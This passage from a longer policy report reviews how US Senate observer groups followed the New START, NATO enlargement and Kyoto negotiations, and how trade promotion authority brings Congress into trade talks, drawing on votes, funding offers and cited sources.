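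In his history of the group for the Federation of American Scientists, Nickolas Roth thinks Lott wanted to weaken the Senate's focus on arms control. He links the change to the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban, although that vote came seven months later, in October 1999. Lott said he wanted better oversight of negotiations. In the announcement of the first 20 members (U.S. Senate, 1999), the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, hoped the new group would be as non-partisan as the old one. The members included Stevens, Lugar, Warner, Kennedy and Moynihan, who had all belonged to the group in its early days, but also Jesse Helms, who opposed both the INF Treaty and START. Kyl was a co-chairman from the start.

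The group then had little to observe, because President George W. Bush's administration sought few binding arms agreements. The main exception, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, was only two or three pages long. The Senate still extended the group's authority to the end of 2006. The resolution, passed in 2003 or 2004, also let the group study any national security issue that the two party leaders chose, according to a summary on the legislative website LegiList. By December 2009, only Richard Lugar and Robert Byrd remained of the group's twelve members in January 1985.

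### Briefings and a trip to Geneva

The 1991 START treaty and its inspections were due to end on 5 December 2009, and Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev wanted a replacement before then. On 1 April Kyl wrote to Rose Gottemoeller, Obama's nominee for the State Department post responsible for the talks, and asked her to start briefing the group as soon as the Senate confirmed her. The State Department replied the next day, promising regular and complete briefings for the group and three Senate committees.

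Kyl had both letters printed in the Congressional Record (2009) on 8 June, ten months before the new treaty was signed. He warned the Senate that day that the administration was heading for an avoidable confrontation. He doubted that anyone had properly analysed how many weapons the United States needed, and he wanted a plan to modernize the ageing laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. He suggested extending the old treaty by a year or two to allow time for the analysis and the plan. Otherwise, he said, the administration should negotiate a narrower treaty or ask Congress for more money for the weapons complex.

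On 6 July Obama and Medvedev announced the range of cuts they were aiming for, and the administration began to brief the group. The meetings were open to everyone on the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees, and about half of those invited came. According to Roth, Senate staff had widened the invitations to stop Kyl from disrupting the meetings. They also made sure that one of the committees' Democratic chairmen, John Kerry or Carl Levin, presided and was ready to answer him. The wider invitations also gave Kyl a larger audience.

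Kyl sat on neither committee, so the group gave him his only official place in the negotiations. In November he and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, were the only senators who went to Geneva to observe the talks. The group's rules required them to file a classified memo in the Senate's security office, where members and their designated staff could read it.

On 21 November Kyl gave the Senate an unclassified account, printed in the Congressional Record (2009). He praised Gottemoeller as capable and said he still hoped to support the treaty, but he complained that the negotiators had agreed on cuts first and turned to verification only recently. He was also "shocked" that the two delegations had hardly discussed what would happen between the old treaty's expiry and the new one's entry into force, which he said "borders on malpractice". He wanted to know how the United States would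 monitor a new Russian mobile missile without its inspectors at the Votkinsk factory, who were already packing up.

Two days later Kyl wrote another memo on the trip, addressed only to the group's Republican members. It appeared on the website of Foreign Policy magazine. Writing separately to one party was a departure for the group. The 1985 observers had reported to the Senate as a bipartisan delegation, and Kyl and Feinstein had done the same in their classified memo.

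Kyl's worry about the gap was reasonable, though Congress had not ignored it. Three days before his speech, Ploughshares' *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Moves to Extend START Verification Measures* (2009) reported that the committee had moved to let inspections continue for six months. The full Senate had yet to act, and the United States also needed Russia to keep admitting inspectors. American inspections in Russia stopped on 5 December, as Kyl had feared. A year later, Obama cited the lack of inspections as a reason for the Senate to approve New START quickly.

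### Missile defence and the negotiating record

In February 2010 Kyl and two other members of the group, John McCain and Joe Lieberman, wrote to the national security adviser, James Jones. They were concerned that Russia was still trying to use the treaty to limit American missile defences, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Kyl Tries to Make Something out of Nothing on New START* (2010). Russia reportedly planned to declare that it could withdraw if those defences grew too much.

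Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in April. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The preamble mentioned missile defence, and Russia issued a statement on the subject, but neither was legally binding. American officials and military leaders said that the treaty did not stop the United States from building the defences it needed and that there was no secret deal.

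Six Republican senators were not satisfied, and on 6 May, a week before Obama sent the treaty to the Senate, they asked him for the negotiating record. The Senate had obtained such records in the 1980s because of the dispute over the ABM Treaty. This time the administration refused, but it gave senators a summary of what the record contained on missile defence.

Reif (2010), in *Sharing New START's Negotiating Record Is Unwarranted*, argued against giving senators the record. It held only the American side's notes, so it could not prove what the Russians had understood, and it was full of positions that negotiators had later dropped. Senators also had less need for it, because every treaty the Senate had approved since the INF Treaty carried that treaty's condition on interpretation, which did not rely on the record. The Foreign Relations Committee had warned in 1988 that if senators routinely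 read these records, negotiators would speak less frankly and start to posture. Reif, who supported New START, suspected that the senators requesting the record wanted delay, since they had asked for it before they received the official text and analysis.

The timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than Reif thought. Senators were supposed to have learned about the American negotiating position as it developed through several months of briefings, so a senator who had attended them could know in May what he still wanted to check. But if the briefings were meant to make such a request unnecessary, they failed with these six. In October, six Republicans led by Jeff Sessions, another member of the group, asked Secretary of State Hillary Clinton for documents from separate talks with Russia on missile defence. According to the Washington Times (2010), they suggested that a refusal could affect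 the debate on New START.

Kerry postponed the Foreign Relations Committee's vote by six weeks to give senators who had doubts time to study the treaty documents and hearing material. By mid-September the Senate had held 21 hearings and the administration had answered more than 900 written questions. The committee approved the treaty on 16 September by 14 votes to 4, with three Republicans in favour: Lugar, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson.

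### The bargain over modernization

The administration conceded most on money for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. Congress had by then required the president to send a modernization plan along with the treaty, and the main negotiation over its funding was with Kyl. White House officials counted at least 30 meetings or conversations with him or his staff about the treaty from August 2009. Collina (2010), in *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START*, gives the successive offers:

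| Date | Offer for the NNSA |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | A budget request for fiscal year 2011 that was 10 percent above the 2010 level |
| May 2010 | $80 billion over ten years, $10 billion more than previously planned |
| 12 November 2010 | $85 billion over ten years, $15 billion more than previously planned, including a 2012 request raised by $600 million to $7.6 billion |

In May the White House also promised $100 billion over the decade for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads. In September it persuaded Congress to include the 2011 increase in a stopgap spending law, which would normally have held the agency's funding at the previous year's level.

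Kyl still thought $80 billion was too little, and he wanted to see the increases in the 2012 budget, which was not due until February 2011. According to undated State Department notes published by The Black Vault (2015), a website that collects released government documents, the department planned to add ten-year funding figures to the modernization plan and settle a timetable for decisions on two types of warhead. Kyl worried that members of Congress who disliked spending or nuclear weapons might cut the money later. But according to the notes, modernization would probably be easier to fund if the Senate approved New START, so Kyl had something to lose if the treaty failed. Lugar made the same point in public when he said the country was unlikely to get either the treaty or modernization without a more realistic approach.

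On 12 November three senior officials flew to Arizona and spent three hours briefing Kyl and his staff on the new figures. The administration had settled its 2012 numbers unusually early so it could show them to him. Gary Samore, Obama's arms control coordinator, said afterwards that the two sides had basically agreed on the funding. On 16 November Kyl announced that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new Congress arrived in January. He thanked the administration for its efforts but cited "complex and unresolved issues related to START and modernization".

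Kyl's allies did not expect Obama to go ahead without him. "If the administration thinks they can push the treaty through without Kyl, good luck," a congressional aide told The Washington Times (2010). White House officials were frustrated, and one said Kyl had suggested taking up the treaty in the session after the November elections. Kerry said no substantive disagreement remained. Kyl soon told The New York Times that "we've probably got all we're going to get out of them" in dollar commitments, which suggests that more money was no longer his main condition.

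On 24 November Kyl and Corker sent their Republican colleagues a memo saying that the new plan met only some of their concerns. They wanted Congress to fund the weapons complex several years ahead, through either a rolling three-year budget or advance funding from 2013. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, called the remaining concerns minor. Clinton forwarded its comment to a colleague that evening and asked whether the team had seen it, according to an email published by The Black Vault (2016).

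### The vote

Obama decided to seek a vote with or without Kyl's support. He brought former secretaries of state from both parties to the White House and collected endorsements from NATO allies. If every senator voted, the treaty needed nine Republican votes in 2010. Waiting until January would have raised that number to 14, because the Democrats had lost seats in the elections.

The Senate voted on 22 December. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and got 71, from all 58 members of the Democratic caucus and 13 Republicans. Thirteen Republican votes would have been one too few in January, and some of those 13 senators were about to retire. Granting Kyl's request for more time could therefore have defeated the treaty, whatever his reasons for asking.

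Four of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty belonged to the group: Lugar, Corker, Thad Cochran and George Voinovich. The Congressional Directory's *Congressional Advisory Boards, Commissions, and Groups* (2009) lists ten Republican members in December 2009. The other six were Kyl, McCain, Sessions, Lindsey Graham, James Risch and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, and all of them voted no. So 40 percent of the group's Republicans (4 of 10) supported the treaty, compared with 28 percent of other Republican senators (9 of 32). If one of the four had voted no, most of that gap would have disappeared.

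Formal membership in the group is a poor measure of who learned about the treaty early, mainly because senators outside the group could attend its briefings if they sat on either of the two committees. Isakson, who voted yes, was one of these senators. Feinstein went to Geneva for the group but is not on the December 2009 list. The membership may also have changed slightly before the vote. An index to the Congressional Record's *National Security* entries for 2010 shows an appointment to the group on 5 August, perhaps to replace Byrd, who had died in June.

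Of the four who voted yes, Lugar needed no persuading. When Kyl backed away in November, Lugar was the only Republican to call openly for a vote that year. The process is more likely to have changed Corker's mind, since he had pressed for more modernization money alongside Kyl and then voted for the treaty, but the money and the hearings may have influenced him more than the briefings did. McCain said on 30 November that he believed the Senate could move forward with the treaty, but he voted against it three weeks later.

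### Did the group help or obstruct?

Levin, who had chaired some of the group's meetings, praised it in a March 2013 debate on committee spending, when its budget was under attack. He said it had brought senators in near the start of the negotiation, let them question officials and give advice, and helped avoid problems when the treaty reached the Senate.

A congressional staffer whom Roth interviewed the following month remembered the meetings very differently. The staffer said that Kyl "was there to look for chinks" in the administration's case and to attack it in front of other senators, and that there "wasn't a getting to yes option". Roth writes that the group became "a courtroom where New START could be prosecuted", and concludes that Kyl used missile defence and modernization to slow the treaty down and to keep the administration from turning to the nuclear test ban, which he strongly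 opposed.

Levin was right that senators raised their concerns early. Kyl asked for modernization in June 2009, complained about verification in November and wrote about missile defence in February 2010, all before the signing. The administration had evidently heard the warning about money, because its first budget increase came before the signing too. The other warnings had less effect. Inspections lapsed in December 2009, and the treaty's preamble still mentioned missile defence. No published evidence links a change in the treaty's text to the group, although its briefings were classified and a small change might have gone unrecorded.

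Levin's claim that the meetings avoided trouble later is harder to accept. The same arguments about missile defence and money came back after the signing, along with the dispute over the negotiating record and the delay in committee. The administration also made its two larger offers of money after the signing, when it was looking for votes, and officials made the last one directly to Kyl in Arizona. The treaty might have had an even harder time without the briefings, but there isn't enough surviving evidence to tell.

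The staffer's account fits Kyl's behaviour in November 2010. He had received a better offer than the one he objected to in the summer and admitted that little more money was available, but he still wanted to delay the vote. Lugar said that senators who would rather not vote look for reasons not to. The separate Republican memo after Geneva also suggests that Kyl was preparing a case for his own party.

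But Kyl had asked for early briefings before the talks were properly under way, and his demand for modernization hardly changed in a year and a half. His fear about inspections proved correct. The founders of the 1985 group had wanted observers to ask hard questions. Kyl also could have delayed the treaty without the group, because it needed two-thirds of the Senate and, as the Republicans' second-ranking leader, he could influence enough votes to threaten it.

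The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in 2013 that Kyl's involvement also helped the treaty's supporters, because his work in the group gave him credibility on nuclear weapons with other Republicans. By negotiating with him, the administration could show them that it was serious about maintaining the arsenal, and some of them accepted the result even though he did not. This seems the most convincing explanation of how consulting a determined critic could have won votes. It could have worked even if Kyl was insincere, but other senators had to value what the administration offered.

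The Center also thought the group had suffered because, unlike in 1985, a vote was always near. Rojansky and Semmel (2010), in *Congress Needs Bigger Role in Arms Control*, called on the Senate that June to revive the old observer group. They considered its successor, the Working Group, less active and its mandate too broad. By then it had been receiving briefings on New START for most of a year.

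### The group since 2010

The Senate extended the group's authority without objection in 2010 (Congressional Record, 2010). In March 2013 it rejected an amendment by Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, to cut the $700,000 set aside for the group. Feinstein and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, became the group's co-chairs that year. Roth thought the group encouraged cooperation between the parties no better under them than it had under Kyl.

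New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. American and Russian officials had discussed further limits in 2020 and again from 2021, but the later talks ended in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Senate's 2010 resolution approving New START says that the United States may make further arms reduction agreements only as treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) points out that presidents can still pursue non-binding commitments, which may not need a Senate vote.

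The group still formally exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, suggests that members of Congress could ask for briefings through it and quotes its power to authorize members to act as official observers on American delegations. The 1999 resolution went further, stating that the group's members "shall act" as observers. The paper lists five hearings that three congressional committees held on arms control and nuclear risks between December 2025 and April 2026, but mentions no recent meeting, briefing or trip by the group. The group's briefings are usually closed, so it may have met without public notice.

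It may soon have talks to observe. On the day of that update, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

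## What happened when senators observed the NATO enlargement and climate talks?

In 1997 the Senate set up two more observer groups modeled on the Arms Control Observer Group. One followed NATO's plan to admit new members from Central Europe, and the other followed the climate talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol. Bill Clinton was president throughout and faced much the same Senate on both. The Senate approved NATO enlargement in April 1998 by 80 votes to 19. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to vote on it.

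### Senators at the Madrid summit

NATO had 16 members in 1997. A country joins through a protocol that amends the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, so the Senate has to consent by a two-thirds vote. Since the treaty counts an attack on one member as an attack on all, senators who vote to admit a country are also promising that the United States will help defend it.

The Senate's party leaders, Trent Lott and Tom Daschle, created the Senate NATO Observer Group in April 1997, three months before the Madrid summit where the allies would decide which countries to invite. Delaware's two senators, Republican William Roth and Democrat Joseph Biden, served as chairman and co-chairman. Daschle (2002), in *The Reestablishment of the Senate NATO Observer Group*, recalled that the group had kept the Senate in touch with NATO and the candidate countries before the summit. Lott said on the same occasion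 that he had wanted the Senate to be "in on the ground floor", and that the group had cut across party lines and committee jurisdictions.

Roth was also president of the North Atlantic Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries, so he already knew many of the people involved. In May he discussed enlargement with the Czech president, Václav Havel. According to RFE/RL's *NATO* (1997), a report by the American-funded broadcaster, the group's immediate priorities were to keep a planned charter with Russia from weakening NATO's decision-making and to ensure that enlargement would continue after the first round.

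The group met several times with Clinton, the secretary of state and other officials. A few weeks before the summit, Roth delivered a letter at the White House from senators who endorsed enlargement and named four countries for membership. The signers included Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, whom reporters still expected to oppose the plan. The fourth country was presumably Slovenia, which Biden had publicly urged Clinton in May to support, according to RFE/RL. Clinton backed only Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. France also wanted Romania and Slovenia, and the allies settled on the three only after hard bargaining, according to *NATO*, a summary of the summit for Congress (Sloan 1997). Clinton could safely refuse the senators this request, because those who wanted four new members were unlikely to vote against three.

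Roth addressed the allied leaders in Madrid and then spoke to the press with three other members of Congress. He said that before voting, senators would want to know what enlargement would cost, and that every NATO member, old or new, had to pay a fair share. He also wanted the administration to settle its plans for Bosnia, where American troops were serving in a NATO force, before the Senate took up enlargement. Nine months before the vote, Havel and the Hungarian prime minister assured the visiting senators in person that they would recommend higher defence budgets (The American Presidency Project, *Press Briefing by Members of Congress*, 1997). Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat in the group, later questioned the three countries' foreign ministers about costs and reported on the meeting during the floor debate (Congressional Record, 1998).

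### Costs, missions and the 1998 vote

The allies signed the protocols on 16 December 1997. In March 1998 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Protocols to the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949* (1998) recommended approval with seven declarations and four conditions. The full Senate then debated enlargement on eight days between 17 March and 30 April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO*, most of the argument was about the cost of enlargement and NATO's current purpose. Each was a subject that Roth had raised in Madrid or that the group had followed from the start.

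Estimates of the cost of enlarging NATO ran from $1.5 billion to $125 billion. In February 1997 the Defense Department estimated $27 billion to $35 billion, including what members would spend on their own forces. NATO's estimate that December was $1.5 billion, of which the United States would pay about $400 million over ten years. Supporters pointed out that NATO had inspected the new members' forces and that American auditors accepted its figure. But much of the drop occurred because NATO's estimate covered only its common budget.

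Ted Stevens, the first chairman of the Arms Control Observer Group, proposed cutting off American money for NATO unless the U.S. share of the common budget fell from about 25 percent to 20 percent. After negotiating with the treaty's supporters, he accepted a milder version that urged the president to seek a reduction of one percentage point a year for five years and capped American payments at their 1998 level unless Congress authorized more. Stevens then voted for enlargement.

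The Senate voted 90 to 9 for a statement on NATO's mission by Jon Kyl, later the main critic of New START. It listed the threats the United States thought NATO should prepare for, such as weapons of mass destruction, and said the alliance should deal with ethnic and religious conflicts only in the North Atlantic area. Senators rejected a stricter proposal from John Ashcroft, a Missouri Republican, who feared NATO was taking on missions its treaty did not allow. They also rejected a three-year pause before further enlargement. None of the terms they accepted required the allies or the new members to renegotiate the protocols.

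With 99 senators voting, enlargement needed 66 votes and got 80. Daschle considered the observer group "central" to this result. Haltzel, a former adviser to Biden, says in his memoir, *The Balkan Wars and NATO Enlargement*, that the Senate gets too little credit for its part in foreign policy and that Congress got NATO enlargement right. Both men were involved, and an earlier vote makes the group's effect look smaller. In 1996, before the group existed, the Senate had voted 81 to 16 for a bill that supported enlargement and identified the same three countries as leading candidates. The group did not visibly enlarge that majority, but it may have helped hold it together once senators had to consider real costs and a binding promise to defend the new members.

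### Finland and Sweden

Lott and Daschle revived the group in June 2002, before NATO's next round of invitations, with Biden as chairman and Helms as co-chairman. Counting the two party leaders, it had 36 members, more than a third of the Senate. They included John Warner and Paul Wellstone, who had argued against enlargement in 1998. The following year the Senate voted 96 to 0 to approve admitting seven more countries to NATO. By then the first enlargement had gone ahead without the crisis some opponents had feared, and that probably persuaded more senators than the briefings did.

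Senators revived the group in 2018 under the Republican Thom Tillis and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen. According to Roll Call's *Senate Plans to Revive NATO Observer Group* (2018), it was expected to meet regularly, perhaps monthly, and to talk with interested parties before NATO summits and ministerial meetings. The group was in place when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Finland and Sweden then applied to join NATO. The Senate approved both countries' membership on 3 August 2022 by 95 votes to 1.

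It is very unlikely that the group decided that vote. Approval needed 64 of the 96 votes, so at least 32 of the senators who voted yes would have had to vote no to defeat it. The invasion had given senators a strong reason to vote yes, and Finland and Sweden were rich countries with capable armed forces, so the old worries about cost mattered little. It is more plausible that the group saved time. The Senate voted within a month of the signing, compared with four and a half months in 1998. Senators who already knew the subject needed less explanation, but the Senate would have moved quickly anyway because of the war.

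### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The climate group started from a much less friendly position. In 1992 the Senate had approved the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which industrialized countries would try to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The target was voluntary, and most of these countries were going to miss it. In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialized countries by the end of 1997. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, exempted developing countries from any new commitments. In 1996 the Clinton administration announced it wanted the new limits to be legally binding.

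Robert Byrd, who had founded the Arms Control Observer Group with Bob Dole, called the exemption a "blunder". He came from West Virginia, a coal state, but he accepted that human activity was probably warming the climate and wanted a treaty. Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican who doubted the science, joined him in writing a resolution. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, said that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that:

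- set new limits on emissions for industrialized countries, unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period; or
- would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution also asked for a detailed analysis of the costs and for a bipartisan group of senators to monitor the talks. It was advice with no legal force. The Senate adopted it by 95 votes to 0 on 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final negotiations in Kyoto.

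Byrd told the Senate that he had acted because senators had to be "included in the takeoff", but the climate talks had begun in Berlin two years earlier, when governments settled which countries the new limits would bind. The NATO group, by contrast, began work before the allies had chosen which countries to invite.

The vote was unanimous, but senators also disagreed a good deal, as the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows. Byrd said that developing countries' commitments had to be binding and begin in the same period as those of rich countries, but the limits did not have to be the same. They could be modest at first and reflect each country's level of development. Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, thought that negotiators could satisfy the resolution without abandoning the Berlin Mandate. Craig Thomas,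 a Wyoming Republican, objected to exempting China and India from "identical regulations". Kyl complained that people were reading the condition in both ways, and James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would oppose the treaty whatever happened.

Senators also disagreed about emissions trading, which lets a country that cuts its emissions more than required sell the surplus to another country. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, considered it vital for American industry, and Byrd was willing to explore it, but Hagel opposed it in any form. The administration knew what the Senate would reject, but these disagreements left it with little idea what two-thirds of senators would accept.

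### Six senators in Kyoto

That autumn Timothy Wirth, the State Department official in charge of the talks, told the Senate's climate observers in a briefing that the Kyoto agreement was very unlikely to include developing countries, according to a floor speech in the Congressional Record. Senators therefore learned before the final negotiations that the administration did not expect to meet their first condition.

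Six senators joined the American delegation in Kyoto in December. Hagel chaired the Senate group, which also included Kerry, Lieberman, the Democrat Max Baucus of Montana, and the Republicans John Chafee of Rhode Island and Mike Enzi of Wyoming. Only Hagel and Enzi had sponsored the resolution. The other four had voted for it but had also argued for action on climate change. The House sent a separate delegation.

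Like the arms control observers in Geneva, the senators could judge the other side for themselves. Baucus met the head of the Chinese delegation, according to an American government report, the National Security Archive's *Third Conference of the Parties to the Climate Convention Update No 6* (1997). Hagel also reportedly met privately with Chinese delegates. They told him politely but firmly that China would not join any treaty requiring it to do more to cut emissions, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Kyoto Daily Bulletin #2* (1997), a newsletter from a conservative campaign group.

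The protocol set binding limits only for industrialized countries. The United States agreed to cut its emissions to 7 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Clinton had wanted only a return to 1990 levels, and the Europeans had asked for a cut of 15 percent. The administration said that, because of other provisions, the real American cut would be about 3 percent, but it had not yet published the calculation.

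American negotiators did get several things senators had asked for. The Kyoto Protocol allowed emissions trading, which Kerry, Chafee and Lieberman had wanted, and it let industrialized countries earn credits for paying for cleaner projects in developing ones. Hagel had asked in July how a treaty would affect the armed forces. The United States was the only country to bring defence officials to Kyoto, and it won an exemption for emissions from multinational military operations under the United Nations.

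But the resolution's central demand was still unmet. Stuart Eizenstat, the chief American negotiator, argued that the new projects would give developing countries the "meaningful" part that the Senate wanted, although the projects did not commit those countries to anything. The observers disagreed about what to do next. Kerry and Lieberman advised Clinton to sign the protocol but wait before sending it to the Senate. Hagel called that dishonest, according to the National Center's *Kyoto Daily Bulletin #8* (1997). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Kyoto Media Advisory* (1997) quoted his complaint that the American position was drifting further and further from the resolution. Both groups opposed the treaty.

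By February 1998 Hagel had vowed to defeat the protocol, and the chairman of the Senate energy committee had declared it "dead on arrival", according to LLRX's *The Kyoto Protocol* (1998). Byrd was more patient. In a January speech in the Congressional Record (1998), he praised the negotiators and called the protocol a work in progress, but said it had almost no chance of winning a two-thirds vote. He said it met neither of the Senate's conditions, partly because nobody had shown what it would cost. He asked Clinton not to sign yet, because signing might lead developing countries to conclude that American demands were not serious.

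The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998. A statement quoted in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *U.S. and Kyoto* argued that signing would give the United States more influence over the unfinished rules on emissions trading. The administration promised not to seek ratification until developing countries took a meaningful part. They did not accept binding limits while Clinton was in office, and he never submitted the protocol to the Senate, as Bang (2012) notes. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

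### Ignored advice or impossible terms?

Clinton's negotiators had a unanimous Senate resolution for more than four months, told senators that they did not expect to satisfy it, and then agreed to a text that did not. Hovi and two colleagues tested three explanations for this in *Why the United States did not become a party*, interviewing 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers. The interviewees most strongly supported the explanation that the administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted an agreement that would make it look climate-friendly. They also gave considerable support to the explanation that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing. They were less convinced that European governments had preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it.

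These are recollections and opinions, and officials who had given up would have had little reason to say so at the time. If they had given up, the observers in Kyoto could not have saved the treaty by explaining the Senate's views, which the administration already understood. The six visiting senators also did not convince every foreign delegation that the Senate meant what it said. Some delegates may have found this harder to believe because two of the six were urging Clinton to sign.

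The other reading is that the Senate asked for something no president could have obtained. Governments at Kyoto decided by consensus and had already agreed in Berlin to exempt developing countries. Those countries argued that rich nations had produced most of the past emissions and could better afford to cut them. Senators had a reasonable reply, since forecasts showed developing countries emitting more than industrialized ones from about 2015. But even Byrd's mild version of the condition required binding commitments from China at Kyoto, and China refused to make any. In Putnam's terms, the range of agreements the Senate would approve did not overlap with the range China would accept. Kerry also pointed out that some of the resolution's sponsors did not want any treaty, and they had no reason to regret setting a condition other countries would refuse.

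The second reading better explains why the Kyoto talks produced nothing the Senate would approve, but it does not explain why Clinton signed the protocol anyway. He could have tried to reopen the Berlin Mandate earlier, asked for more time, or held back his signature as Byrd suggested. Each option would have meant changing his plan, and none was certain to produce a better treaty.

On NATO, Clinton accepted changes that enough senators cared about, such as the cap on spending. He refused to add a fourth new member, but that refusal would lose him no votes. On Kyoto, he won concessions on trading and military emissions but went ahead without the commitments from developing countries that most senators considered essential. Observers seem to help most when the president is prepared to change whatever is likely to lose the vote. But the comparison isn't a fair test of Clinton's willingness to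 do that, because he could meet the Senate's main concerns about NATO without asking another government to change the protocols, while on climate he needed the agreement of China and more than a hundred other countries.

The Byrd-Hagel resolution also applied to later climate agreements. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, it influenced the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations but apparently played no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether the United States should stay in the 2015 Paris Agreement. President Obama had joined that agreement without submitting it to the Senate.

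## How do trade statutes bring Congress into negotiations?

At Kyoto, American negotiators agreed to terms that senators had already said they would not accept. Much the same thing had happened in trade talks 30 years earlier, and Congress eventually responded with a new kind of law. Under trade promotion authority, called fast track until 2002, Congress sets goals for trade negotiations and requires the president to consult it during them. In return, the House and Senate promise a prompt vote on the result, without amendments. Congress has passed several of these temporary laws since 1974, and the latest expired in July 2021.

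### The bargain of 1974

For about 150 years Congress set tariffs itself. In 1934 it began to let presidents cut them by agreement with other countries, within limits it set beforehand. The cuts took effect without another vote. Congress could easily supervise these agreements because a tariff is a number and members knew how far the president could go.

Congress can't easily approve rules on product safety or government purchasing in advance, because their content isn't settled until the talks end. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks (1963–1967), American negotiators promised to change how the United States valued imports for customs and how it acted against dumping, the sale of imports at unfairly low prices. Both promises required changes in American law. According to *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* (Fergusson, 2015), Congress had passed a resolution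 in 1966 telling the Johnson administration not to make commitments of this kind. The administration ignored it, and Congress refused to carry out the two agreements.

The president's power to cut tariffs expired in 1967, and Congress did not renew it for seven years. President Nixon wanted new authority for the next world trade talks, the Tokyo Round. Members of Congress wanted control over any rules that would change American law, but foreign governments did not want to bargain with the president's negotiators and then with Congress. By amending the bill that carried out an agreement, Congress could remove terms that another country had made concessions to get. The Senate Finance Committee reported in 1974 that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance of a vote within a definite time.

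The Trade Act of 1974 required the president to consult the relevant committees during the talks, notify Congress 90 days before signing, and accept ten members of Congress as advisers to the delegation. In return, the House and Senate promised to vote on the implementing bill by a deadline and not to amend it.

The Tokyo Round produced agreements on government purchasing, product standards, customs rules and antidumping procedures. In July 1979 the House approved the implementing bill by 395 votes to 7 and the Senate by 90 to 4. Customs rules and antidumping were the two subjects Congress had refused to act on after the Kennedy Round, so these votes are probably the best evidence that the bargain worked. But both the terms and many of the members of Congress had changed by 1979.

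Congress has renewed the authority several times since. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) gives the final votes:

| Law | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 323–36 | 72–4 |
| 1979 (the Tokyo Round law) | 395–7 | 90–4 |
| 1984 | 386–1 | 96–0 |
| 1988 | 376–45 | 85–11 |
| 1993 (short extension for one set of talks) | 295–126 | 76–16 |
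| 2002 | 215–212 | 64–34 |
| 2015 | 218–208 | 60–38 |

Support for fast track clearly fell, though the votes are only a rough measure of it because some of these laws also dealt with many other trade matters. The main dispute was over labour and environmental standards, which many Democrats wanted trade agreements to enforce and many Republicans wanted to keep limited. The authority lapsed from 1994 to 2002 and again from 2007 to 2015. During the first lapse, in 1998, the House voted down a renewal by 243 to 180.

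The laws of 1984 and 1988 also gave Congress a say before negotiations began. The president had to give notice of planned talks to the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, which handle taxes and trade. Either committee could then vote within 60 days to deny the fast procedure to any resulting agreement. Congress left this veto out of the laws of 2002 and 2015.

### The 2015 law from first notice to final vote

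The 2015 law is the most detailed version. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019) describes its procedure. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) is the only free trade agreement to have completed that procedure. It replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force among the same three countries since 1994.

| Step | Deadline in the 2015 law | What happened with the USMCA |
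|---|---|---|
| President notifies Congress of talks | 90 days before they begin | Notice on 18 May 2017; talks began on 16 August |
| Administration publishes detailed goals | 30 days before talks begin | 17 July 2017 |
| President gives notice of signing | 90 days before signing | Notice on 31 August 2018; signing on 30 November |
| Administration publishes the text | 60 days before signing | Negotiators finished on 30 September 2018 |
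| President lists the changes needed in U.S. law | Within 60 days after signing | 29 January 2019 |
| U.S. International Trade Commission reports on economic effects | Within 105 days after signing | A government shutdown delayed the report |
| Congress votes | Fixed limits once the president submits the bill | House on 19 December 2019; Senate on 16 January 2020 |

Congress writes its negotiating objectives into the law. Some are broad, such as promoting economic growth. The "principal" objectives cover particular subjects, from farm exports to state-owned companies, with 21 for agriculture alone. An agreement has to make progress towards the principal objectives to qualify for the fast procedure.

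One objective deals with governments that hold down the value of their currency to make their exports cheaper. It defines the practice partly as "protracted large scale intervention in one direction in the exchange market", which is specific enough to distinguish it from a central bank's ordinary efforts to stimulate its own economy. The objective is much looser about remedies, allowing negotiators to seek enforceable rules or settle for monitoring, reporting or "other means". Senators chose this flexibility deliberately, voting 51 to 48 against an amendment that demanded strong and enforceable rules and 70 to 29 for the looser wording.

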